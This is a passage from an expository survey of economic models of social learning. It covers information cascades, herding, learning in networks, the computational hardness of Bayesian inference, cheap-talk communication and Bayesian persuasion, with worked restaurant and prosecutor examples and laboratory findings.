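Banerjee shows that a large enough group can do better if the first few people choose without seeing each other's choices. In the restaurant example, if eleven residents chose this way, everyone after them could infer eleven tips and would be right at least 92% of the time, though the eleven themselves would be right only 70% of the time. For the same reason, Bikhchandani and his co-authors suggest that a patient who wants a second opinion might choose not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

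They also look for cascades in medical history. For decades surgeons routinely removed children's tonsils without evidence from controlled studies. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate of the operation and others had three times the national rate, and investigators could find no explanation except local medical opinion. This is what you'd expect if each region had its own cascade. But doctors in a region may also have trained together or feared criticism for departing from local custom, and the rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. According to the 1992 paper, most real cases involve a mixture of causes. Laboratory experiments can remove the other causes and test whether people reason as the model assumes.

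### Herds without cascades

In a herd, everyone takes the same action from some point on, but some of them might have acted differently if their signals had been stronger. In a cascade, no signal they could have received would have changed their action. Herds and cascades occur together in the restaurant example because all tips are equally strong.

In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) study what happens when signals vary in strength. Ohio State lecture notes of the same title, on their work, give an example in which a signal can move an even belief as low as 0.4 or as high as 0.67, but no further. Suppose each diner in turn goes to the Italian restaurant. An onlooker's belief that it is better rises from 0.5 to 0.571, then 0.593, then 0.598. It keeps approaching 0.6 but never reaches it. At 0.6, even the strongest signal for the French restaurant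 could only make a diner indifferent. Below 0.6, there is always some chance that the next diner will choose the French restaurant, so a cascade never starts, but that chance shrinks so quickly that a herd forms anyway. Economists call this a *limit cascade*.

These herds can be wrong too. In this example, the public belief in the Italian restaurant ends up at either 0.6 or one third. Its average must equal the starting belief of 0.5, so it ends at 0.6 with probability 0.625. A herd at the Italian restaurant is right 60% of the time, and a herd at the French restaurant is right two thirds of the time. Overall, 62.5% of herds are right, compared with about 56% of people who use only their own signal.

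### When wrong herds cannot last

Smith and Sørensen's best-known result is that wrong herds last only if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. When signals are limited in this way, or *bounded*, public evidence can come to outweigh any signal a person might receive. With *unbounded* signals, there is always some chance that the next person's signal will be strong enough to overrule the public evidence. Normally distributed signals are unbounded, because extreme values are rare but possible.

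Unbounded signals lead to the truth because the public belief cannot settle short of certainty. If it did, a roughly constant share of people would have signals strong enough to make them dissent, and that share would depend on which restaurant was better. An onlooker could then identify the better restaurant by counting dissenters down a long enough line, so the public belief would not have settled after all.

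The Ohio State notes also include an unbounded example. After $n$ diners in a row choose the Italian restaurant, the public odds in its favour are $2n+1$ to 1, so after ten diners the public belief in it is about 0.95. If the next diner goes to the French restaurant, that belief falls to about one third, however long the run was, because only someone with a very strong tip would have broken it. Wolitzky concludes that a small share of experts can prevent wrong herds, as long as other people recognise a dissenter as an expert and don't assume the choice was a mistake.

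It is hard to say whether real signals are unbounded. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue in their survey that no data could distinguish a world with extremely rare, decisive signals from one without them, and they treat the choice between assuming bounded or unbounded signals as largely a matter of convenience.

Even very strong signals may not help if people want different things. In an example from the notes, 70% of the drivers on a Texas highway are going to Houston and 30% to Dallas. They choose between a high road and a low road, but nobody knows which suits which destination. If everyone knew, the high road would carry either 70% or 30% of the traffic. But at some intermediate belief, the high road's expected share is the same in both cases. Drivers then learn nothing from watching the traffic, even though they all use their own information. Smith and Sørensen call this *confounded learning*.

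### Finer choices

Wrong herds also depend on people having only a few options. *Learning from others and herding* (Vives, 2009) describes Lee's 1993 result that if people can choose from a continuous range and are rewarded for getting close to the best option, the group eventually finds it. For example, if residents are penalized by the square of their error, they name their exact beliefs, so later residents can infer every tip. Herds form in Banerjee's model despite its continuous range only because people get no reward for coming close.

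However, a few extra options can make things worse. The survey gives an example with this squared loss and tips that are right 70% of the time. If the only options are 0 and 1, Ann follows her tip and has an expected loss of 0.3. If she can also choose 1/2, which has an expected loss of only 0.25, she chooses it whatever her tip was. Bob learns nothing from her choice and does the same, as does everyone after him. With five options, the typical error (the root mean square) falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. But if tips are right only 51% of the time, people do no better with 49 options than with three.

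### Seeing only some of the earlier choices

In real life few people see every earlier choice. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues show in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2011) that a group can still learn the truth. If signals are unbounded, it will do so as long as people far enough down the line are almost sure to see someone from the recent past. You could copy a recent person you can see and do as well as they did on average. But your own signal will sometimes be strong enough to justify a different choice, so you can do slightly better. These improvements continue down the line until there is nothing left to gain. Learning can fail if infinitely many people see only the same few early choices, because later evidence never reaches them.

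If signals are bounded, learning still fails in most networks, but it succeeds in some where people see random sets of earlier choices. Wolitzky gives a simple case where limited observation helps. Every hundredth person sees nobody else's choice, and everyone knows this. These people have to follow their own tips, so each of their choices is as informative as seeing the tip itself. After 10,000 diners there are 100 such choices, usually more than enough to identify the better restaurant. Economists call these people "sacrificial lambs" because they do worse than they would by following the crowd.

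Some choices are more visible than others. For example, a website may show purchases more often than decisions not to buy. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, proves that Bayesian agents can still learn the truth if their private signals are strong enough and they know how the records are selected. Suppose a site shows 80% of visits to the Italian restaurant and 10% of visits to the French one, and you see 80 Italian visits and 10 French ones. Dividing each count by its display rate gives about 100 visits to each. If you also know who has chosen, you can infer that someone whose visit doesn't appear is more likely to have gone to the French restaurant.

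This correction can go badly wrong if people are even slightly mistaken about the selection rule. If you believe that the site shows every Italian visit, you will take any missing entry as proof of a French one. If the site actually leaves out one Italian visit in a thousand, you will sometimes be wrong. Zhao shows that arbitrarily small errors about the rule can make learning fail permanently, so no single margin of error is safe for all the rules under which well-informed agents would learn. The result doesn't imply that every small error is harmful, and Zhao leaves open whether any particular rule has a safe margin.

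### How slowly people learn

Vives concludes that wrong herds are not a robust prediction, since they disappear when choices are continuous or signals are unbounded. Slow learning is more robust, because fewer people act on their own signals as the public belief approaches the truth, and each choice becomes less informative.

In the unbounded example from the Ohio State notes, each diner who joins an unbroken run at the Italian restaurant adds only 2 to the odds in its favour. If diners could see one another's signals, the odds would grow exponentially. When the Italian is the better restaurant, there is a 64% chance that nobody ever goes to the wrong one. Yet the average position of the last mistake is infinite, because the chance that the first mistake comes at the $n$th diner falls only in proportion to $1/n^2$, which is too slow to keep the average finite.

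Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, prove that people always learn more slowly from choices than from visible signals. The logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the number of people, $t$, when signals are visible, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log t}$ when people see choices and the signals are normally distributed. If each signal alone is right 70% of the time, their formula implies that a million choices give about as much information as ten visible signals.

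The average time until the last mistake is also infinite when signals are normally distributed. But Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that it is finite if very strong signals are common enough, because dissenters then soon interrupt any wrong run. This contradicts a 1996 draft of Smith and Sørensen's paper, which stated that the average is infinite whenever a correct herd is inevitable, unless some signals reveal the truth outright. With suitable signals, learning from choices can come as close as you like to the speed of learning from visible signals, though it never matches it. The survey notes that when strong signals are rare, an observer may be unable to distinguish a group that is learning very slowly from one that has stopped.

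## Agents who keep observing each other in a network

A diner in the herding models chooses only once, but friends who eat out every week can respond to what the others did last time. This gives them a chance to correct early mistakes, but it also makes their choices harder to interpret. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that information can now travel in loops. Your choice may influence someone who influences someone you watch, so part of what you see later may reflect your own earlier choice.

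Most work on this problem starts from Gale and Kariv's 2003 model. Each agent gets one private signal at the start. In every round, each agent takes one of a finite number of actions, having seen what their neighbours did in earlier rounds. Agents are *myopic*, meaning they choose what looks best this round, even if another action would help them learn more. They also get no feedback on whether they chose well, which is unrealistic when the choice is between restaurants. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), in *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, give the better example of parents who decide each night whether to lay a baby on its back or its stomach. They can see what other parents do, but presumably not how their own choice affects the baby's health.

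### The imitation principle

Suppose Bob can see what Ann does. Whatever she did last week, he can do this week, so he never has to do worse than she did. If $u$ is the payoff and $a_t$ the action in week $t$, then

$$E[u(a_t^{\text{Bob}})]\ \ge\ E[u(a_{t-1}^{\text{Ann}})]$$

Economists call this the *imitation principle*. It is most useful in a *strongly connected* network, where a chain of observation leads from every agent to every other. Ann may not see Bob, but she may see someone who sees him, and a similar chain leads from Bob back to Ann. In the long run each therefore does at least as well as the other, so they do equally well.

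Neighbours can therefore go on choosing differently only if they are indifferent between the two options. Suppose there were some chance that Ann settled on the Italian restaurant while Bob settled on the French one and strictly preferred it. Bob would then expect to do better than by copying her whenever this happened, and no worse the rest of the time. On average he would do better than Ann, but we have just seen that they do equally well.

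Gale and Kariv stated this result for myopic agents. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) reports that Gale and Kariv's argument contained an error, which Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille corrected in 2009. These three also proved the result for a large class of games in which agents care about the future.

Patient agents may choose badly today to draw information out of others, so the simple inequality can fail. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, prove a weaker version. Let $\delta$ be the weight an agent puts on next week relative to this week, and let an agent's shortfall be how much worse they do on average than someone who knows the state. Bob's shortfall this week can be at most $1/(1-\delta)$ times Ann's last week. If it were larger, he would do better to repeat Ann's last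 choice forever, even if his own plan led to perfect choices from next week on. With $\delta=0.9$, his shortfall can be up to ten times hers.

Agreement may take a long time. For myopic agents with two options, the best general guarantee that Hązła and colleagues cite is agreement within $n\cdot 2^n$ rounds for $n$ agents, which is 10,240 rounds for ten agents. They did not know whether this bound could be improved.

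### What an action leaves out

The agents in these models agree on what to do but may still hold different beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a tip that is either weak (right with probability 0.6) or strong (right with probability 0.8). Both strengths are equally likely, and only the person with the tip knows its strength. The prior is even. Someone who sees only Ann's first choice treats it as a tip that is right with probability 0.7.

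If both go to the Italian restaurant in the first week, both will go there forever, whatever the strength of their tips. Someone with a strong tip now believes with probability 0.90 that the Italian restaurant is better, and someone with a weak tip believes it with probability 0.78. Neither belief will change, because their later choices reveal nothing new. A choice shows only which side of a threshold a belief is on, and both beliefs are well above the threshold for choosing the Italian restaurant.

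Ann and Bob learn more if they start at different restaurants. In the second week, someone with a weak tip switches and someone with a strong tip stays, so their choices reveal how strong the tips were. If one tip was strong and the other weak, both end up at the restaurant that the strong tip favoured. If both were weak, Ann and Bob swap restaurants, realise that their tips cancel, and are left indifferent. This is the case in which neighbours may go on disagreeing.

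A group can also agree on an action when its pooled evidence strongly favours another. Suppose that ten friends start with a prior of 0.8 for the Italian restaurant and that every tip is right with probability 0.7. All ten tips favour the French restaurant. Each friend's belief in the Italian falls to 0.63, so all ten still go there. They would have gone there with the opposite tip too, so nobody learns anything from the others' choices, and all ten go back every week. The pooled odds are about 1,200 to 1 in favour of the French restaurant. If the friends told each other their exact beliefs, they would discover this at once.

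Deshpande and colleagues describe a general pattern in which agents who see only each other's actions eventually agree, but usually not on the posterior they would reach by pooling their signals. Gale and Kariv had already asked whether agents would settle on the action they would choose if all signals were public, and wrote that "there is no reason why this should be the case".

### When a large network finds the truth

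In a large enough network, agents may find the truth without recovering every signal. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012) prove in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* that myopic agents settle on the right action with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows, provided that observation is mutual and the network is connected. The shape of the network doesn't otherwise matter. They assume an even prior, which rules out the case of the ten friends, and signals whose strength varies continuously, which rules out ties. The result holds even when signals are bounded, whereas in the herding models bounded signals let wrong herds last even when everyone sees all the earlier choices.

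The paper on strategic agents explains the idea using an infinite grid in which everyone watches four neighbours and everyone's position looks the same:

1. Everyone eventually settles on the same action. By some late week $T$, any particular person has settled, except with a small probability $\varepsilon$.
2. Pick two people more than $2T$ steps apart. No information from one person's surroundings has had time to reach the other, so given the state, their actions in week $T$ are independent.
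3. These actions are nevertheless the same, except with probability of about $2\varepsilon$.
4. Two independent choices can almost always match only if each is almost certain in advance. So, given the state, nearly everyone's action in week $T$ is predictable.
5. Signals are informative, so people are right more often than not. The predictable action must therefore be the right one.

This argument works only if people are far enough apart to form their opinions separately. Mossel and colleagues show how it fails in a network with a royal family. Five royals watch each other, and commoners in a long line each watch all five royals and their own neighbours. One royal watches one commoner, so the network is strongly connected. Suppose tips are right 70% of the time and all five royals get wrong tips. Even a commoner whose own tip and two neighbours all point the other way has only three tips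 against five, so everyone follows the royals forever. The chance that all five royals get wrong tips is $0.3^5$, or about one in 400, and adding more commoners does not reduce it.

When agents are patient, mutual observation no longer guarantees learning. Mossel and colleagues prove that patient agents learn in any equilibrium if the network is *egalitarian*, meaning that nobody watches more than some fixed number of people, and that if you watch someone, a chain of observation of at most some fixed length leads back from them to you. The royal family network violates the second requirement because the chains from the royals back to most commoners are long.

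Their "mad king" example shows how learning can fail without the first requirement. The king and many people watch each other, but the people can't see one another. The king also exchanges observations with a small court and with a regent, who watches a large bureaucracy. In the equilibrium they construct, the people ignore their tips and all choose the same action in the first two rounds. If any of them did otherwise, the king would play the other action forever, and they would lose the chance to learn from him. Within a few rounds the king's choice reflects what the bureaucracy knows, and the people copy it. Because the people's own tips are lost, the chance of failure stays fixed however many people there are. Myopic people on the same network would follow their tips in the first round, and would learn. The example is less convincing than the royal family because it depends on the king's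 threat. Mossel and colleagues could not show that the king would want to carry it out, and they suspect that he would not.

### A limit on speed

A newer group of models gives every agent a fresh private signal each round. Everyone could then learn the truth alone, given enough time, so the interesting question is how much faster they learn by watching each other. Economists measure this by the *learning rate* $r$, the exponential rate at which mistakes vanish:

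$$r=\liminf_{t\to\infty}\,-\frac{1}{t}\log P(\text{mistake in round }t)$$

After a large number of rounds $t$, the chance of a mistake is roughly $e^{-rt}$, where $r$ is the rate of learning. For someone learning alone from tips that are right with probability $p$, $r = -\ln\!\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)$. At $p=0.7$, $r$ is about 0.087, so with one tip a week, the chance of a mistake halves about every eight weeks. If $n$ friends show each other their tips, they learn $n$ times as fast.

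When agents see only each other's actions, adding more agents soon brings little further benefit. In *Rational Groupthink*, Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) prove that when myopic agents all observe each other, their learning rate stays below a fixed limit however large the group is. With normally distributed signals, four agents who share their signals eventually make fewer mistakes than a group of any size that sees only actions.

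They trace this to an event they call *rational groupthink*. Suppose that, by chance, everyone starts at the wrong restaurant. Each week in which nobody leaves is further evidence for staying, so leaving takes increasingly strong private evidence. Meanwhile everyone's private tips keep accumulating, and most of them are right. If the wrong consensus lasts long enough, it becomes almost certain that every member's own tips, taken alone, strongly favour the other restaurant. This can't happen to someone learning alone, whose mistakes always match their own evidence. A larger group has more potential dissenters, but each of them needs stronger evidence to dissent, so long runs of groupthink remain too likely for the group to learn quickly.

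Huang and colleagues extend the limit to every strongly connected network and to patient agents, for signals of bounded strength. By the imitation principle, all agents in such a network learn at the same rate. An agent's log-odds are the sum of a social part, which comes from watching others, and a private part, which comes from the agent's own signals. The private part can grow by at most a fixed amount $M$ per round. If agents learned faster than $M$, the social part would grow faster than $M$ and would eventually outweigh anything a private signal could contribute. Agents would then ignore their own signals, their actions would reveal nothing new, and the social part would stop growing. Agents therefore can't learn faster than $M$. The same mechanism limits how well market prices can reflect what traders know, since traders who could read everything from the price would have no reason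 to act on their own information.

If each signal is right 90% of the time, a network of 1,000 people learns no faster than ten people who share their signals, so at least 99% of the information is lost. An agent whom nobody watches can learn faster than this limit. For example, if a critic sees the choices of everyone in a town and the other residents see nobody's, the critic learns faster as the town grows, but the other residents learn only as fast as they would alone.

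These limits concern late rounds, and a large group may already be nearly certain by then. If 100 friends with 70% tips all watch each other, the first week's choices reveal all 100 tips, and the majority is almost sure to be right. Harel and colleagues separate the effect of group size from that of having more information by making each signal weaker as the group grows, so that the total information per round stays fixed. In a very large group, nearly everyone follows the first-round majority for as many rounds as you like, and is right at most 84% of the time. If they pooled their signals, they would be right about 98% of the time by the fourth round. Huang and colleagues also calculated the first ten rounds for myopic agents who each watch two neighbours on a long line, and found that in every round they did worse than five people who share their signals.

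You might blame all this on selfish agents who don't care whether their choices inform anyone else. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, shows that selfishness is not the cause. Even if a planner chose everyone's rules of behaviour, the slowest learner could not beat a limit that depends only on the signals. For tips that are right with probability $p$, this limit is

$$(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

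At $p=0.7$ this limit is 0.34, so the slowest learner's chance of a mistake halves about every two weeks at best, however many friends there are. At $p=0.9$ it is about 3.4 times the rate of a lone learner, much tighter than the earlier limit.

The reason is that each action has to serve two purposes, being right and informing others. People are right most often if they stay with a consensus even when their own signals oppose it, but then their actions don't reveal those signals to others. If everyone is so reluctant to leave the Italian restaurant that they almost never leave it by mistake when it is better, there is some chance that they will all stay there forever when it is worse.

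Coordination still helps, and Brandl constructs rules that bring everyone's learning rate as close as you like to the limit in a large enough group. When everyone can see everyone else, each person follows their own accumulated signals if these clearly favour one option, and otherwise does what most people did in the previous round. With signals that are right 75% of the time, a lone learner's rate is 0.144 and the limit is 0.549, so coordination can make everyone learn nearly four times as fast. But self-interested people would not keep to these rules, because any one of them could do better by always following the majority. Brandl leaves open whether any equilibrium on any network lets everyone learn faster than they would alone.

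The limit disappears if people have a harmless way to signal. Suppose the better restaurant has a terrace and an indoor room that are equally pleasant. Friends could sit on the terrace when that week's tip favoured the Italian restaurant and indoors when it favoured the French one. They would then learn as fast as if they had shown each other their tips. Brandl notes that when everyone can see everyone else, even self-interested people would be willing to signal this way.

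### How hard the calculation is

All the results on Bayesian agents assume that people can work out what their neighbours' choices imply. This is easy for the first two weeks. In the first week, with an even prior, everyone follows their own tip. In the second, each person adds up the evidence in their neighbours' tips. By the third week, Ann's neighbours have been watching other people, perhaps the same people, so she can no longer treat their choices as separate pieces of evidence.

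Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, prove that this third step is already NP-hard. A method that solved it quickly in every case would also quickly solve thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Suppose Ann watches many friends who have no tips of their own. Each friend watches two strangers, and goes to the Italian restaurant in the second week if at least one of them went there in the first. Ann sees all her friends go there. To judge how strong this evidence is, she needs to know how few strangers with favourable tips could account for it. This is a standard hard problem in computer science called vertex cover, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link.

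An approximate answer can be just as hard to find. Hązła and colleagues add one more person, whose evidence points the other way. They set the strength of that evidence so that Ann should be almost certain of the Italian if the smallest set is large and almost certain of the French if it is small. Ann can't tell which without solving the hard problem. They prove a similar result for people who state their exact beliefs. In 2018, Hązła and colleagues showed that when people observe each other's actions over many rounds, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe to be harder still.

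The general method in the 2017 paper is to list every combination of signals that people might have received, work out what everyone would have done in each case, and cross out the combinations that don't fit the observed actions. With 30 people and two possible tips each, Ann would start with more than half a billion combinations, even after ruling out those that conflict with her own tip.

These are worst-case results. The proofs use specially designed networks and, when people observe actions, patterns of signals that are extremely unlikely to arise. Hazła and colleagues leave open whether the problem is hard in typical cases. They also give a fast method for networks in which you see everyone your neighbours see, as in the herding models where each diner sees all the earlier choices. The calculation is also manageable if only a few people can influence you, even indirectly. When signals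 are normally distributed and people state their exact beliefs, the calculation stays manageable and agreement doesn't take long.

Hązła and colleagues suggest that this difficulty might help explain why honest people disagree despite Aumann's theorem. This is more plausible for a large network than for two people arguing, since the hardness proofs depend on agents having to reason about people they can't see. The theorems on agreement and learning still hold, because they describe what would happen if everyone calculated correctly. But the hardness results make it hard to believe that people in a complicated network behave as the theorems assume, and Mossel and colleagues present their results as benchmarks, not predictions. This objection applies less to Brandl's speed limit, which holds for any rule for choosing actions, including crude rules of thumb.

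## Speakers who choose messages for their effect

So far the agents have learned from honest statements of belief, or from choices that other people made for their own benefit. But people often choose their words to influence what a listener thinks or does. Economists and language researchers both model a speaker who weighs the expected utility of each message, and both draw on a kind of game that David Lewis described in *Convention*. The two fields make different assumptions about what the speaker wants and how far ahead the speaker and listener think. If speakers and listeners want different things, a group may fail to pool its evidence even though everyone is free to talk.

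### Signals that start without a meaning

In Lewis's best-known example, the sexton of a Boston church sees whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Paul Revere sees only how many lanterns the sexton hangs in the belfry, and must decide which warning to give. Both men want the warning to be correct. One lantern for land and two for sea would work, but so would the reverse. Each plan is an *equilibrium*, meaning neither man could do better by changing his own part alone.

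For Lewis, a signal's meaning is a convention of this kind. People keep to it because they expect others to, though another convention would have worked as well. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) points out that these expectations extend to strangers. An English speaker can order an espresso in any café in the United States and get roughly the same drink.

Shared interests make perfect communication possible but don't guarantee it. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, Revere has no reason to look, and if Revere never looks, the sexton has no reason to vary the number. This is also an equilibrium, which economists call *babbling*. If both routes are equally likely, Revere is right half the time. With three equally likely routes and three signals, communication can also be partly successful in equilibrium. The sexton might use one signal for two of the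 routes and the other two signals interchangeably for the third. Revere is then right two thirds of the time, and neither can improve on this by changing strategy alone.

### An adviser who wants a little more

According to Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that talk works differently when interests coincide than when they conflict. Curiosity about the cases in between led to the standard economic model, published in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The model describes *cheap talk*, in which messages are free to send and the listener cannot check them.

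Suppose an adviser knows the right level of spending on some programme, a number $t$ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A president who doesn't know $t$ chooses the level $y$. The president loses $(y-t)^2$, so she wants $y$ to equal $t$. The adviser loses $(y-t-b)^2$, so he wants $y$ to be $b$ higher than $t$, and both of them know this. If the president believed every number he gave, he would report $t+b$, and she would then have no reason to believe him.

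A coarser report can still be credible. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works out the case where the adviser says only whether $t$ is below or above a cut-off $t_1$. After "low", the president's best choice is the middle of the lower interval, $t_1/2$. After "high", it is the middle of the upper one, $(1+t_1)/2$. An adviser who sees exactly $t_1$ must be indifferent between the two, so his ideal level has to lie halfway between them:

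$$t_1+b=\frac12\left(\frac{t_1}{2}+\frac{1+t_1}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t_1=\frac12-2b$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the president spends either 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. If he sees less than 0.3 he prefers 0.15, and if he sees more he prefers 0.65, so he never wants to lie. The "high" interval has to be the longer one because the adviser would like to exaggerate, and the longer interval means that exaggerating would raise spending too far above what he wants.

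With more messages, the same condition holds at every boundary and makes each interval $4b$ longer than the one below it. For $N$ messages, these extra lengths add up to $2bN(N-1)$, which must be less than 1. At a bias of 0.1, three messages would need 1.2, so at most two are possible. At a bias of 0.01, at most seven are possible, and with seven the lowest interval is about 0.02 wide and the highest about 0.26. At a bias of 1/4, the lower of two intervals would have no width, so at this bias or any larger one the adviser can convey nothing.

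Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium of their model divides the scale into intervals in this way. Wolitzky gives a short argument that the number of intervals is limited. For any two decisions the adviser can bring about, there is a state at which he is indifferent between them, and at that state both his ideal level and the president's lie between the two decisions. Since those ideals differ, the decisions can't be very close together, so only finitely many fit on the scale.

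With a bias of 0.1, the two messages cut the president's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The adviser's average loss is hers plus $b^2$, or 0.041. Both would do better if he could bind himself to tell the truth, because his loss would fall to 0.01 and hers to zero.

Babbling is still an equilibrium here, as it is in every cheap-talk game. Chen, Kartik and Sobel argued in 2008 for setting it aside, using a test that Wolitzky describes. The test is whether an adviser who sees the lowest possible state would want to prove it if he could. Under babbling the president spends 0.5, so an adviser who knows that $t$ is 0 and wants to spend 0.1 would rather prove the state and get 0. With two messages he already gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so he would not want to prove the state. In this example, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes the test.

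### Conditions that let more information through

Honesty breaks down so easily in this model partly because the adviser can exaggerate by a tiny amount. If $t$ could only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, any exaggeration would have to be at least 1/4. For an adviser with a bias below 1/8, exaggerating that much would lead to a result further from his target than telling the truth would, so he reports the exact state. The residents in the restaurant models also hold discrete evidence, a tip one way or the other, so members of a group like theirs could still be honest with each other despite small differences in what they want.

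Having more than one subject to talk about can also help a speaker communicate. Wolitzky describes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both, but the seller doesn't care which good she sells, so she has no reason to lie about which is better. If the value of each good and the value of keeping the money are all equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, telling the buyer which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky doubts whether equilibria in which the speaker is indifferent between messages are always robust. Even a slight private preference for selling one of the goods might decide what the seller says.

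A president with two advisers can compare their answers. If both know the state exactly, she can threaten to make a decision they both hate whenever their answers differ. Each adviser then does best to tell the truth as long as the other does. This wouldn't work well in the models of the earlier sections, where every agent has a separate and unreliable signal, because two honest agents would often disagree.

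Other models limit lying directly. In Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, speakers incur a penalty for a false report, and the penalty grows with the report's distance from the truth. In another group of models, which began with Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, speakers can hide evidence but not fake it. Hiding rarely works in these models. Suppose sellers can prove their product's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 0.5. Every seller above 0.5 then provides proof, so buyers should expect a silent seller's product to be at 0.25, and sellers above 0.25 provide proof too. This continues until every seller except the worst gains by providing proof.

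Actual buyers are less suspicious. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, cite research by Mathios on salad dressings. Before the law required nutrition labels, low-fat dressings carried them and a range of high-fat ones did not. Once labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell. If buyers had already drawn the right conclusion from a missing label, the law would not have changed sales.

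### A prosecutor who designs the investigation

The adviser with a bias of 0.1 would gain if he could commit in advance to telling the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a speaker who can commit to any rule for choosing messages, and find that telling the truth is often not the best choice.

In their main example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right, and convicts a defendant if she thinks he is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor wants convictions whatever the truth. He designs the investigation, for instance by choosing which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must by law report its full outcome. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% of defendants if the investigation always revealed the truth.

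The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty, and 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. Out of 1,000 defendants, it points to all 300 who are guilty and to 300 of the 700 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she thinks a defendant it points to is guilty with probability one half, and convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

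No other design can beat this. A Bayesian's beliefs after seeing evidence must average out to the prior, which is 0.3 here. If the judge convicts with probability $q$, and only at beliefs of at least 0.5, those cases alone contribute at least $0.5q$ to the average. So $q$ can't exceed 0.6.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She is right about the 400 people she acquits and half of the 600 she convicts, or 70% of the total, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. A stricter standard of proof would protect defendants. If she convicted only when her belief in guilt was 0.9 or more, the prosecutor could get at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, of defendants convicted, slightly more than the 30% convicted after a perfect investigation.

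The prosecutor benefits because the judge can only convict or acquit. If the judge instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same under every investigation, because the average probability she assigns to guilt would be the same.

### How much commitment the prosecutor needs

If the prosecutor could see the result and then say whatever he liked, he would always announce guilt, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that commitment is a strong assumption and list settings where it is reasonable. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Researchers must register clinical trials in advance to publish in a major journal. Schools commit to a grading scale before they know how students will do. Wolitzky thinks the assumption is often inappropriate, which is one reason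 economists are now studying so many variants.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies cases between cheap talk and full commitment. In its example, a central bank publishes an honest official report with some probability, and otherwise says what the country's leader wants. Suppose the prosecutor can likewise sometimes secretly replace the result of his investigation with "guilty". If the chance of this is at most 3/7, he can still get 60% of defendants convicted by designing a stricter investigation. If the chance is any higher, he accuses too many innocent people however strict the investigation is, and the judge never convicts.

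The prosecutor also has to know what the judge initially believes. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an inexperienced prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge was only just persuaded in each conviction and certain of innocence in each acquittal, 20% of defendants are guilty. If she was certain of guilt in each conviction and nearly persuaded in each acquittal, close to 70% are. A prosecutor who used the 3/7 design when only 20% were guilty would get no convictions, because the probability that a defendant the design pointed to was guilty would be only 0.37. The paper derives the best designs for a prosecutor who wants to guard against the worst case.

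### Biased speakers in the laboratory

Experiments support the main prediction about cheap talk, that more information gets through when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. Fréchette and colleagues recount that Dickhaut and others found this in 1995. Cai and Wang confirmed it in 2006, but their speakers were more truthful than the equilibrium predicts and their listeners more trusting.

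To test the persuasion model, Fréchette and colleagues used an urn with two blue balls and one red one. The computer draws a ball, and the receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour. The sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Before the draw, the sender publicly commits to how often they will send the message "red" for each colour. In theory, the sender should always send "red" for a red ball and send it half the time for a blue one. Seventy people played 25 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last ten.

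Receivers guessed red 57% of the time when its probability was above one half and 11% of the time when it was below. They responded to the evidence, but far less sharply than payoff-maximising Bayesians, who would always have guessed red in the first case and never in the second. Against these receivers, senders still earned most by hiding some of the truth, though slightly less of it than would be optimal in theory. About 35% of the senders' choices were close to the predicted strategy. Another 29% revealed nearly everything, and 24% revealed almost nothing.

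In other versions, senders could sometimes change the message after seeing the ball. They revealed more in their original plan than in their revisions when they could lie, and less when they could hide the colour but not lie about it. The theory predicts both patterns, and an aversion to lying would not explain the second.

With full commitment, senders should reveal the same amount whether or not they can lie, but they revealed much more when lying was banned. In the published version, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) attribute the gap to "commitment blindness" in some senders. This explanation fits the theory that, without commitment, senders reveal everything if they can't lie and convey nothing if they can.

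### Speakers who want to be understood

Researchers on language usually assume that the speaker wants the listener to have true beliefs. They study how listeners so often understand more than the words literally mean. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed the *Rational Speech Act model* in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents it as three layers of reasoning about an utterance $u$ and a state $s$.

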